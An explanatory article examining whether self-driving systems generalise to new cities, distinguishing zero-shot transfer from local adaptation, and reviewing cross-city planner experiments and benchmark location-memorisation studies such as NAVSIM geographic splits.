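# Do self-driving systems hold up in new cities, and what does that say about claims of general AI competence?

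## What does it mean for a driving system to generalise to a new city?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and monitors the road. Engineers grade these cars by how much they still need a person. At level 2, a human driver supervises at every moment. At level 3, the car drives itself, but someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no human driver within the conditions its maker designed it for. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are level 4, and the industry uses "rider-only" for driving with no human driver in the car or at remote controls. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs one such service. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

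Self-driving services have mostly spread one city at a time. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) attribute this to differences in road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact, and note that self-driving cars still work reliably on only a small fraction of the world's roads. But developers increasingly advertise cars that can drive in places where they weren't trained. The British company Wayve, for example, says in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) that it took one model to 90 cities without retraining it.

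AI developers often test a system in some situations and then claim that it will perform well in others. This is a claim of general competence, and outsiders can seldom check it. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because a city is a definite place, the date a service opens there is public, and crashes leave records. But people use "it generalises" to mean several things, and the same launch may be evidence for the claim in one sense and against it in another.

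### From sensors to a planned path

Waymo's cars carry three kinds of sensor. Cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, and radar tracks speed and works in rain, fog and dust. The software must use these data to work out what is around the car, predict what each cyclist, pedestrian and driver will do next, and choose a path.

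Programmers once wrote much of this by hand. In an example from Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a programmer might decide that the record for another vehicle should hold its type, its speed and whether its indicator was on. The rest of the software could not use anything the programmer left out. Now the training process determines what the record holds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one neural network fuses sensor data into objects, while a slower one, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets odd scenes such as a vehicle on fire beside a clear lane. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Tesla and Wayve present their systems as single networks, and Wayve argues that this makes its system easier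 to bring to new cities. Understanding AI suspects that the designs differ less than either side admits. All three companies train "end to end", meaning that the training process passes corrections for a bad final decision back through the whole network.

The driving policy is the learned part of a self-driving system, which turns what the car senses into a planned path. The automated driving system is the whole product that drives the car, including the sensors, the rest of the software, the maps and the built-in limits. Waymo's system includes much more than the policy. A separate layer checks every path the policy proposes against physical constraints and traffic law, and can block it. The cars also carry detailed maps, which Waymo likens to a memory because they let the onboard computer use its processing power for whatever has changed. Wayve says its model does not rely on such maps.

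Driverless cars can also get help from remote assistance staff, who answer a car's questions or suggest a path but don't steer it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish these "remote assistants" from "remote drivers", who brake and steer in real time.

Suppose a tree has grown over a stop sign. A car with the sign on its map stops, but a car that relies on its cameras may not. In a new city, the first car stops because someone mapped the street, so its stopping is no evidence of how its driving policy would handle an unmapped street.

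### Operating limits

Every level 4 system has what engineers call an "operational design domain", the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which it has approval to drive. The company sets most of these limits itself. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer that wants to open a service must name its limits and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside them. It must also list the conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or construction zones, and give local authorities a list of every public road it will use, with the days and hours. The department can add restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

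Other countries are moving the same way. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for these systems in June 2026. The draft had makers describe their systems' limits by geography, road type, speed limit, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). So a claim that a system drives in Phoenix always means that it drives on certain streets there under certain conditions.

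California requires the maker of an ordinary passenger car to drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended operating limits before it gets a first permit, and 25,000 before it changes the terms of an existing one. These miles are for testing, and the company doesn't have to retrain on what it records. But by the time the service opens, the company has a lot of local data, and outsiders can't tell from the opening whether it used them. If anyone ever tests the driving policy without local training, it is probably in the first days of test driving, when few outsiders are watching.

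### How one city differs from another

Training fits a driving policy to the situations in its data. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the policy meets in use. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) lists several types, including covariate shift and concept shift. If X is what the car senses and Y is the right response, covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). The car meets a different mix of scenes, but the right response to each scene stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same scene calls for a different response.

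Snow is mostly covariate shift, and so are unfamiliar junctions, such as a five-way crossing for a policy trained on a street grid. The same is true of the lifelike mannequins in Los Angeles' Fashion District, which Waymo's 2022 post *Cities, freeways, airports* gives as an example of a local challenge.

Concept shift is harder to deal with than covariate shift. More driving at home can make up for some covariate shift, since rare scenes turn up sooner or later, but it cannot teach a convention that does not exist there. An empty two-lane road can look much the same in Boston and Singapore, but cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. In most of the US, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, while a British driver must wait. Signs also differ between countries, and emergency vehicles differ even within one. In City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*,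 Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, says that sirens vary slightly from city to city and that solid and flashing lights mean different things in different cities. Some local habits are not in any law. In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver waiting to turn left goes first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers allow it.

For this reason, Ullrich and colleagues argue that full generalisation across all environments is neither realistic nor appropriate. A policy that behaved identically in Boston and Singapore would be wrong in one of them. They propose a shared foundation tuned separately for each country, with national borders as the logical boundaries. Panigrahi's sirens and the Pittsburgh left suggest that some differences are more local than national.

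The difficulty of a new city also depends on how much its driving conditions differ from those the system was trained on. Waymo prepared for winter in Denver by running its cars in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, as Quartz (2026) reported. The policy's training has to cover snow, but not necessarily snow in Denver. A report that a system worked in a new city therefore means little unless we know how much that city differed from the training conditions.

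### Four things "it generalises" can mean

The strongest meaning is zero-shot transfer, in which the developer uses the system in a new place without training it on data from that place or adjusting it for that place. Wayve's "zero retraining" is an example. Even when the driving policy is unchanged, though, the system as a whole can have local help. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a zero-shot policy trains only on data from its source city, but in the new city it still receives the positions of nearby lanes and road edges from a map that someone had to make.

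A more modest claim is that the system transfers after local adaptation, which covers any data collection, mapping, retraining or rule change made for the new place. The amount of work varies widely, so a statement that a system "adapts to new cities" doesn't specify how much was needed. Wang and colleagues propose a light version, in which the policy practises in a simulator built from the new city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, without any recordings of local drivers. Wayve collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks to adapt its British-trained system, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo's preparation for Tokyo is more extensive. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu first drove the cars manually to map central districts, The Robot Report wrote, and the system had to learn left-hand traffic. The drivers have continued collecting data for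 the adaptation since April 2025, according to an account by Nihon Kotsu's Ichiro Kawanabe that Waymo published.

An even weaker claim is that the system transfers after adaptation and with tighter operating limits than it had before. In this case, the company changes both the system and the conditions it is tested in. It may exclude freeways, a difficult district, or snowy nights. Such limits are often responsible, but a clean safety record within them is evidence only about driving under those conditions.

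The weakest claim is that the company can repeat its launch process, which includes mapping a city, training a depot crew, briefing the police and fire services, and opening on time. This is a claim about the company more than the car. Company statements can easily mix these meanings, and Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) mentions a "generalizable Driver", refinement "as needed" and an operational "playbook" within two paragraphs.

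An invented case shows how much they can differ. A company has a policy that learned to drive in a dry city laid out on a grid. It moves to Port Ellery, which has hills, winter snow and a tram line down the main street. In the first week, engineers test the unchanged policy at 200 junctions with a human behind the wheel, who has to take over at 60 of them. The company then maps the city, records several months of local driving and retrains the policy. When the cars go through the same junctions again, the human takes over at 8, every time either beside the tram line or in snow. The company drops the main street from its service area, suspends rides when snow falls, and opens to the public nine months after it arrived, as it did in its previous four cities.

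The newspapers report Port Ellery as the fifth successful launch in a row, and they are right about the launch process. The cars also drive well on the streets and in the weather the company chose, so the claim that the system transfers with adaptation and tighter limits still holds. The claim that it transfers with adaptation alone does not, because retraining left the trams and the snow unsolved. Zero-shot transfer failed in the first week, when the unmodified policy could not handle 60 of the 200 junctions. Passengers see only the finished service, so they could not tell Port Ellery from a city where the unmodified policy had handled everything on the first day and the company had restricted the map out of caution.

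### Launches as a natural experiment

Launching a self-driving system in one city after another looks rather like an experiment. In a natural experiment, who gets the treatment depends on something close to chance rather than on the researcher. *Leveraging change point detection to discover natural experiments in data* cites the example of the economist Joshua Angrist, who used the Vietnam draft lottery to measure how military service affected men's lifetime earnings. The lottery picked men without regard to schooling or ambition, so later differences in pay are hard to attribute to either.

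Some researchers use the term "natural experiment" more loosely. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* applies it to any event outside a researcher's control that divides people into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. City launches meet that definition, but not the stricter one from the political scientist Thad Dunning, which *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* describes. Under his definition, allocation must be as good as random, and anything less is a quasi-experiment. Robotaxi launches aren't close to random, because the company picks the city, date, streets and weather conditions, and it has good reason to pick those where it expects to do well.

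Four kinds of evidence are available. In experiments on research models, scientists train a policy in some cities and test it in others, and they control what goes into the training. Public information about launches shows where and when each company opened, and often how it prepared. Disengagement reports count how often a failure or safety concern during testing led to a switch from automated to human driving. Crash records let analysts compare a fleet's crashes per million miles with a human benchmark, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads in the same area.

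## What happens when a research model trained in one city is tested in another?

Researchers can withhold all data from one city during training, then measure how much worse a driving policy does there. A launch in a new city only resembles this experiment. Most published tests are easier because researchers train and test on the same mix of cities, so a model can do better by memorising the places. A geographic split prevents this by keeping every test location out of the training data.

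In 2024, Lan Feng and colleagues built UniTraj, a common framework for comparing models that predict where vehicles will go next. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, even leading models trained on large datasets struggled in new cities. More recent experiments test whether the same is true of models that plan the car's own path.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct version of the experiment in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They trained one copy of a planner called LAW on 2.1 hours of Boston driving and another on 1.7 hours of Singapore driving. They then tested both copies, without adjustment, on about 25 minutes of new recordings from each city.

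The test is "open-loop", which means the planner draws a path from a recorded moment but never steers. The path covers the next three seconds, with a point every half second. The researchers measure the average distance between that path and the human driver's, and count how often the planned path would have hit something. Never having to recover from its own mistakes makes the test easier for the planner, but the test is also harsh, since it counts a sensible path as an error if the human took a different one.

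In the standard version, LAW processes camera images with a Swin Transformer, an image network that had previously learned to classify labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its average path errors were:

| | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 0.60 m | 5.86 m |
| Trained in Singapore | 1.11 m | 0.87 m |

The planner trained in Boston performed badly in Singapore. Its path was already 3.55 m off after one second, and its collision rate rose from 0.32% in Boston to 6.19%. The planner trained in Singapore did much better in Boston, where its collision rate was 0.62%, compared with 0.58% in Singapore.

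Naeinian and colleagues summarise each move with an error ratio:

R(train → test) = error in the test city ÷ error of the same planner in its training city

A ratio of 1 means no loss in performance. Training in Boston and testing in Singapore gives 5.86/0.60, or 9.77, while the reverse gives 1.11/0.87, or 1.28. For collisions, the Boston to Singapore ratio is 6.19/0.32, or 19.34, as the paper's table shows; its abstract incorrectly gives 19.43. Naeinian and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two directions that transfer between cities is structurally asymmetric, and they suspect that Singapore's left-hand traffic is part of the reason.

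### Which error to divide by

The ratio compares a planner's error in the new city with its error at home, but the two cities are not equally hard. A planner trained and tested in Singapore has an error of 0.87 m, compared with 0.60 m for one trained and tested in Boston. Singapore's streets may be harder, or the Singapore planner may have learned less because it had 1.7 hours of training rather than 2.1. Either way, the Boston planner moves from an easier test to a harder one, and the ratio counts the whole difference in error as a failure to transfer. The Singapore planner moves to an easier test, which hides part of its loss in accuracy.

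Someone deciding whether to use an imported planner would want to know how much worse it is than one trained locally. To find that out, we divide down the columns of the table instead of along the rows:

Boston → Singapore: 5.86/0.87 ≈ 6.7

Singapore → Boston: 1.11/0.60 = 1.85

About half of the apparent asymmetry between the two directions came from the choice of baseline. Under the original formula, the loss in one direction is 7.6 times the loss in the other, but with the local planner as the baseline, it is 3.6 times. Changing the denominator multiplies one ratio by 0.87/0.60 and divides the other by the same amount, so the quotient of the two shrinks by a factor of (0.87/0.60)², or about 2.1.

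The choice can even reverse the answer. Naeinian and colleagues ran a second experiment on NAVSIM, a benchmark with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. NAVSIM simulates the car following its planned path and gives it a score from 0 to 100, called PDMS, for which higher is better:

PDMS = no collisions × stays on road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe margins + 2 × comfort) / 12

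A path that leaves the road scores zero, however smooth it is, because the first two terms multiply everything else. On this benchmark, a standard planner trained in Boston scored 73.3 in Boston and 41.5 in Singapore. One trained in Singapore scored 41.0 in Singapore and 45.5 in Boston. Moving to the other city lowered the Boston-trained planner's score by 43% and raised the Singapore-trained planner's by 11%. The two planners scored about the same in Singapore, but the Singapore-trained planner was far behind in Boston.

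The most likely explanation is that the Singapore planner is weak everywhere. It had 5.8 hours of training data, while the Boston planner had 12.1 and the Las Vegas planner 72.7. The Las Vegas planner beat the local one in both Singapore (45.3) and Pittsburgh (55.1 against 52.9), and a planner trained on all four cities scored 59.9 in Singapore. When the local training set is this small, training on local data can matter less than training on more data overall.

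### Pretraining the image network

Naeinian and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss. A planner can only use what its image network extracts from the camera, so they tried networks trained by different methods. One of these, I-JEPA, hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict a compact description of them from the rest. Because this needs no human labels, the team could pretrain the network on nuScenes driving images. They then froze the network, so that it stayed fixed while they trained the LAW planner on top of it using Boston data.

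This planner, trained in Boston, had an error of 0.79 m there and 0.95 m in Singapore. The ratio of Singapore error to Boston error fell from 9.77 to 1.20, and the planner collided slightly less in Singapore than in Boston. Its Singapore error is also close to the 0.87 m of the standard planner trained in Singapore, so the improvement holds whether we compare that error with the planner's own error in Boston or with the error of a planner trained locally.

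But the result may depend on Singapore images. Naeinian and colleagues pretrained the network on nuScenes, which contains both cities, and they don't say that they excluded Singapore. If they didn't, only the planner was new to the city, because the network it relied on had already been trained on images of Singapore's streets. That would be a useful way to adapt a system to a new city, since unlabelled video is easy to collect, but it would not be zero-shot transfer.

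The result is also fragile. With square images instead of wide ones, the same method had an error of 4.05 m in Singapore. When the team trained the wide-image version in Singapore instead of Boston, its error was 2.50 m in Singapore and 3.50 m in Boston. An appendix table lists the Boston-trained planner's error in Boston as 1.38 m, not 0.79 m, which would make the ratio 0.69. All of these figures come from single training runs, so nobody knows how much they would change if the team retrained with different random numbers.

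A planner that is equally bad everywhere also has a ratio near 1. One planner, which used an image network called DINOv2, erred by 3.69 m in Singapore, where it was trained, and by 3.80 m in Boston, for a ratio of 1.03.

### Other planners lose much less

Three other teams have moved planners between the same two cities using nuScenes. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested two planners, VAD and SparseDrive, in both directions. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained SparseDrive in Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, introduced a benchmark called CityTransfer-Bench, which trains models on all the Singapore scenes and tests them on all the Boston ones. This table gives the path errors in the new city, before any adaptation:

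| Planner | Boston → Singapore | Singapore → Boston |
|---|---|---|
| LAW, standard version (Naeinian and colleagues) | 5.86 m | 1.11 m |
| VAD (Yasarla and colleagues) | 1.25 m | 1.16 m |
| SparseDrive (Yasarla and colleagues) | 0.90 m | 1.01 m |
| SparseDrive (Fang and colleagues) | 1.06 to 1.32 m | not tested |
| UniAD (Qian and colleagues) | not tested | 1.05 m |

The teams' scoring rules may differ in detail, so small differences in this table mean little. But 5.86 m is more than four times any other figure. One unlucky training run probably didn't cause it, because LAW with a large frozen I-JEPA network, pretrained on ImageNet, had almost the same error (5.87 m). More likely, something about LAW that other planners don't share makes it break down in Singapore after training on two hours of Boston data. The tenfold loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance planners in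 general lose between Boston and Singapore.

The asymmetry mostly disappears too. VAD does slightly worse in Singapore and SparseDrive slightly worse in Boston. Even for LAW, which direction of transfer is harder depends on the image network. When Naeinian and colleagues let the large I-JEPA network keep learning during planner training, the Boston-trained planner erred by 3.61 m in Singapore, and the Singapore-trained planner by 5.60 m in Boston.

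SparseDrive's accuracy drops moderately in a new city. Fang and colleagues measured an error of 0.61 m in Boston and errors 1.7 to 2.2 times as large in Singapore. The collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore. That is 10 to 51 times as high, but the ratio is misleading because the Boston rate was so small, and collisions remained rare in Singapore.

Yasarla and colleagues also measured how much local data helps. When they continued SparseDrive's training on recordings from the new city, its error fell from 0.90 m to 0.54 m in Singapore and from 1.01 m to 0.67 m in Boston. The same training hardly helped VAD, whose error in Singapore fell from 1.25 m to 1.19 m. Their method, RoCA, builds a library of typical traffic situations, each paired with a suitable path. In a new scene, it finds the most similar entries, combines their paths, and estimates how uncertain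 the result is. SparseDrive trained with RoCA in Boston had an error of 0.79 m in Singapore with no local data, and 0.49 m after training on Singapore recordings. Training on only 5% of those recordings, chosen because RoCA's uncertainty estimates were highest for them, reduced the error to 0.67 m, which is 40% of the improvement from using all of them.

In CityTransfer-Bench, Qian and colleagues found that UniAD's path error in Boston was 1.05 m after training in Singapore alone and 0.87 m after training on both cities. Some of this gap of about 20% must reflect the amount of data, since the two cities together supplied more than twice as many training samples. The loss was far greater when they tested whether a model could label the road and objects around the car from its cameras, with the overlap between the model's labels and the true ones falling from 76% to 43%.

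A model can misread much of a street and still plan a nearly normal path, probably because most cars keep doing what they were already doing over most three-second periods. A planner that assumes this will usually plan a path close to the human driver's, even if it misreads the junction ahead. A low path error in a new city is therefore weak evidence that a planner understands the city.

### Practising on the new city's map

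A harder test runs the planner in a simulator, where its actions affect the situations it faces next. Wang and colleagues used one to test NOMAD, their method for adapting a policy using a map instead of local recordings. They took scenes from the nuPlan dataset, which covers the same four cities as NAVSIM.

The researchers first train a policy to copy human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston. Next, they fill pieces of Singapore's lane map with invented traffic, using a simple program that places cars on lanes and gives each one a plausible speed and a destination further along the road. They make eight versions of each piece of map, for a total of 25,600 practice scenes. The program sets only starting positions, speeds and destinations, so it provides no information about how a Singaporean would drive the route.

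Copies of the Boston policy then drive every moving car in these scenes at once. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The policy learns by trial and error from the experience of all the copies. Left to chase points alone, it would learn to reach destinations in ways no human drives, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty for drifting away from the original policy:

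objective = reward term − 0.08 × D(Boston policy ‖ new policy)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the Boston policy's. It is large when the new policy abandons actions that were likely under the Boston policy. The new policy can still abandon them where doing so earns enough extra reward, as when staying on the right means meeting oncoming traffic. Training runs for a billion steps, which takes 72 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

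In the test, the policy had nine seconds to reach its destination in each of 800 recorded Singapore scenes that it had not practised on. The original Boston policy succeeded 42% of the time. After practice, it succeeded 87% to 94% of the time, depending on which saved version the researchers chose. They repeated the training five times, so this result is more reliable than the single runs of Naeinian and colleagues.

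The Boston policy succeeded in only 56% of scenes in Boston. In Singapore, its success rate was about 13 points below that of a policy copied from Singaporean drivers, which itself succeeded in only 55% of scenes there. Practice on the Singapore map then raised the Boston policy's success rate by about 50 points. About 13 of those points made up for the change of city, and the other 32 to 39 were improvement beyond what either copied policy had achieved in its own city.

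To test whether it matters where the policy practises, Wang and colleagues let another copy of the Boston policy practise only in Boston. In Singapore, it did better than the original but much worse than NOMAD. They also trained a policy with both recordings of Singaporean drivers and practice in Singapore, and it did only modestly better than NOMAD. So once a policy can practise, the local map provides most of the benefit that recordings of local drivers would bring.

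The types of failure suggest roughly how much of the gap comes from road layout. The Boston policy failed in 57.7% of the Singapore scenes and NOMAD in 7.7%. Scenes in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Most of the rest came from fewer cars running out of time. Collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, a small part of the improvement. In one example, the Boston policy drifted off a Singapore road that was narrower than the ones it had trained on.

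I would not read the 70% as the exact share of the difference between the cities, though.

The Boston policy failed in 44% of scenes even in Boston, so some of those cars would have left the road anywhere. The simulator also has no cameras and gives the policy the exact positions of lanes, road edges and other cars, so unfamiliar signs, lighting and buildings cannot cause failures. Within those limits, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that road layout matters much more than the behaviour of other drivers.

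The differences in layout go beyond which side of the road cars drive on. Wang and colleagues flipped the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, as in Boston, and tested the original Boston policy again. Its success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. Practice also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right. These results count against left-hand traffic as the main explanation for the failures in Singapore, although some simulated cars drifted into the oncoming lane and crashed head-on.

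All of nuPlan's Singapore recordings come from a single district, one-north, so NOMAD trained on the same road network it was later tested on. A robotaxi company that maps its service area before opening is in a similar position. The result is little evidence of how NOMAD would drive on unmapped streets. Wang and colleagues also note that a map leaves out local customs. When they replaced the copies in the test with cars that replayed recorded human driving, NOMAD's success rate fell, though it stayed far above the original policy's.

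### More cities or more data?

A developer could also prepare for unknown cities by training in more places from the start. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, argues that geographic variety in the training data matters more than the amount of data. His model takes the positions and movements of up to 21 road users and predicts a compressed description of what they will do next, but it doesn't drive. Its "surprise score" is the gap between this prediction and the description of what they actually did, so lower is better.

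Jaiswal trained one set of models on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan and another on 63,000 scenes drawn at random from nuPlan and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. He tested both on Argoverse 2 scenes from Miami and Austin. The mixed models' average surprise score was 0.228, 16.5% lower than the nuPlan models' 0.273.

Although Jaiswal kept the test scenes out of training, the mixed models still trained on other scenes from Miami and Austin, because the Argoverse 2 training scenes come from those two cities. These make up about 200,000 of the 263,000 scenes in the combined pool, so a random draw of 63,000 would contain roughly 48,000 of them. The comparison is therefore between models with no local data and models with mostly local data. It also counts nuPlan as one geography, although it covers four cities on two continents.

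Another of Jaiswal's results fits the argument better. A model trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes alone scored 0.264, worse than the mixed models despite having three times as much data, all of it local. But this was a single run whose training became unstable, and he treats it as a reference point, not a robust finding. The scores are also hard to compare because each measures surprise in terms of that model's own compressed descriptions, so a lower score may mean that the descriptions vary less, not that the predictions are better.

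*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a cleaner test of whether training on other cities helps. The researchers trained a small add-on for an existing planner on three of nuPlan's cities and tested it in the fourth, Singapore. With no data from Singapore, the add-on reduced the planner's sideways error there from 8.64 m to 5.60 m on average over three runs. The three training cities all drive on the right, so some of what a planner learns from them must carry over to left-hand traffic. The remaining error is still larger than the width of a traffic lane.

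### From small models to commercial fleets

Commercial systems learn from far more driving than these research models. Wayve collected 500 hours of driving to adapt its British system to America, more than 200 times the Boston data that Naeinian and colleagues used, and Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles. Many of the failures in these experiments look like the result of too little training. More data from almost anywhere would probably make a planner less likely to leave the road on an ordinary bend, for example. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that policies copied from human drivers become more robust as their training sets grow larger and more varied. Commercial systems therefore probably lose less performance in a new city than these models did.

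More data from the same places will not fix concept shift, where the right response to a situation changes from one city to another. Wang and colleagues see this limit in Wayve's experience. A large model transferred directly to cities that resembled its training data, but it needed local demonstrations where traffic patterns were distinctly different. Commercial systems can also use maps, and NOMAD suggests that a map helps a lot, at least for a policy that can train on it.

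In one way, the experiments are too lenient a test of commercial driving. The 800 test scenes in Singapore last nine seconds each, or two hours in total, and the best version of NOMAD still failed about 6% of them. Robotaxi companies count crashes per million miles. A commercial policy that crashed twice as often in a new city as in its old one could pass 800 such scenes in each city, and the test would show no difference.

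## Do driving benchmarks reward models for remembering places?

NAVSIM, the benchmark behind the PDMS scores above, normally tests planners in the same four cities they trained in. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), Poh, Rösch and Stiller found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's 12,146 standard test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

*Unified Driving Tokens* (2026), which uses NAVSIM, states that the test split "does not overlap with the training data". The test recordings do come from different drives with different traffic, but they show the same kerbs, lanes and buildings as the training recordings. A model that memorised these in training can plan partly from memory, much as a language model can score well on test questions that were in its training text.

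### An old problem in map prediction

Researchers first measured this effect in models that use camera images to map the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car. Many teams tested these models on nuScenes, whose creators had divided the recordings with object detection in mind. Testing an object detector on a street from its training data does little harm, because the cars and pedestrians have changed, but a mapping model has to predict the same map it saw in training.

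Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *StreamMapNet* that more than 84% of the locations in the nuScenes validation set also appeared in the training set, as did 54% in Argoverse 2. When they used a nuScenes split with little overlap, the accuracy of every model they compared fell by about half. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found a larger drop on a geographic split, from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 for the best camera-based model. Training it on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its accuracy by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic one. Almost all the apparent benefit of the extra data came from memorising the same streets.

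On Argoverse 2, which covers more ground and has less overlap, the same model fell only from 65.3 to 55.2, so broader data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Two years later, *Polymap* (2025) noted that most methods still used the original nuScenes split. A newer model in *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) scored 90.1 on nuScenes scenes inside the area its training data covered and 39.3 on scenes outside it.

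None of this proved that driving scores were inflated too, since a planner can do well with a poor map.

### Two training sets, one set of test scenes

Poh and colleagues divided NAVSIM's four cities again, assigning whole districts to training, validation or testing, because deleting the overlapping test scenes would have left very few. Every city still appears in all three sets, so this geographic split tests models on new streets in familiar cities. Only 0.2% of test scenes now lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

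Poh and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the original split and another on the geographic split. Scoring each copy on its own test set would be misleading, because the two test sets contain different mixes of cities. By that measure, one model lost only 0.3 points and another gained 2.3. They therefore scored both copies on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Unlike the geographic copy, the original copy had usually trained on other drives through the same places.

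| Model | Original copy | Geographic copy | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar. Latent TransFuser uses only cameras, as does DrivoR, a leading planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) presented in *Driving on Registers*. Ego-MLP plans from the car's own motion and past path without sensing its surroundings, so it cannot recognise a place.

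This makes Ego-MLP a useful control. The two training sets differ in more than their overlap with the test scenes; for example, the geographic one has about 50% more Singapore scenes. If the geographic set were worse training data for these 7,941 test scenes, Ego-MLP's score should also drop, and it did, by 1.5 points. Subtracting that from the other models' losses leaves about 4.5 points for DiffusionDrive, 2.3 for Latent TransFuser and 1.9 for DrivoR. These are rough estimates, since a model with cameras may be more sensitive to the choice of training scenes than one without.

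The last two columns of the table are stronger evidence. Poh and colleagues divided the scenes into 6,769 where a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction and 1,172 where none had. If the original training set taught better driving in general, models trained on it should do better in both groups, but they did better only where a training drive had passed. At the other places, the copy of Latent TransFuser trained on the geographic split scored higher, though this result depends on about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. The team trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split, and the overall pattern held for every pairing of those runs. They trained DrivoR only once per split.

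Most of the lost points come from scenes where the plan scored zero. The share of these scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the average score in the remaining scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. Some of the zeros reflect small errors, because PDMS gives zero to any path that leaves the road, even slightly. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, the geographic copies planned a path a few decimetres too far left, and their score fell from 98 to 0. About half of DrivoR's loss comes from leaving the road by less than half a metre, while the largest part of DiffusionDrive's loss comes from bigger departures.

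### Roads that no camera can see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also predict a map of their surroundings, which gives more direct evidence of memorisation. About 65% of the mapped area is out of view, either outside the camera images or blocked by something. Latent TransFuser gives clearer evidence, since DiffusionDrive's lidar might detect some of what its cameras miss.

Poh and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted road and the true road on a scale from 0 to 1. The original copy of Latent TransFuser scored 0.63 on visible road and 0.59 on hidden road, while the geographic copy scored 0.54 and 0.40. For the centre lines of lanes, the original copy was slightly more accurate out of view (0.26) than in view (0.25), while the geographic copy scored only 0.07 out of view. The model uses images from a single moment, so it had no view of the hidden road from a few seconds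 earlier. Both copies could predict some of the hidden road from the visible part, because roads tend to continue.

In one scene, the cameras showed what looked like drivable ground that the benchmark's official map didn't include. The geographic copies marked it as drivable, but the original copies left it out, which suggests that they were reproducing the map they had trained on.

This effect occurs even without training on maps. When Poh and colleagues removed the map task, the gap between the two copies of DiffusionDrive stayed at about 5.5 points, and the gap for Latent TransFuser grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR's score also fell, though it never had a map task.

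### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

Three months earlier, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) had concluded that memorised locations were an "unlikely primary explanation" for DrivoR's performance. Its main experiment tested a different kind of memory by replacing DrivoR's camera input with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. DrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIM with the stored data, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. With a detailed map in place of the stored data, it scored 86.6.

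A planner can therefore do very well on NAVSIM without detecting the traffic around it. The test covers only four seconds, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver was already braking. If the planner also has the road layout, it can continue cautiously and usually avoid trouble. So a model that has memorised the layout already has most of what it needs to score well.

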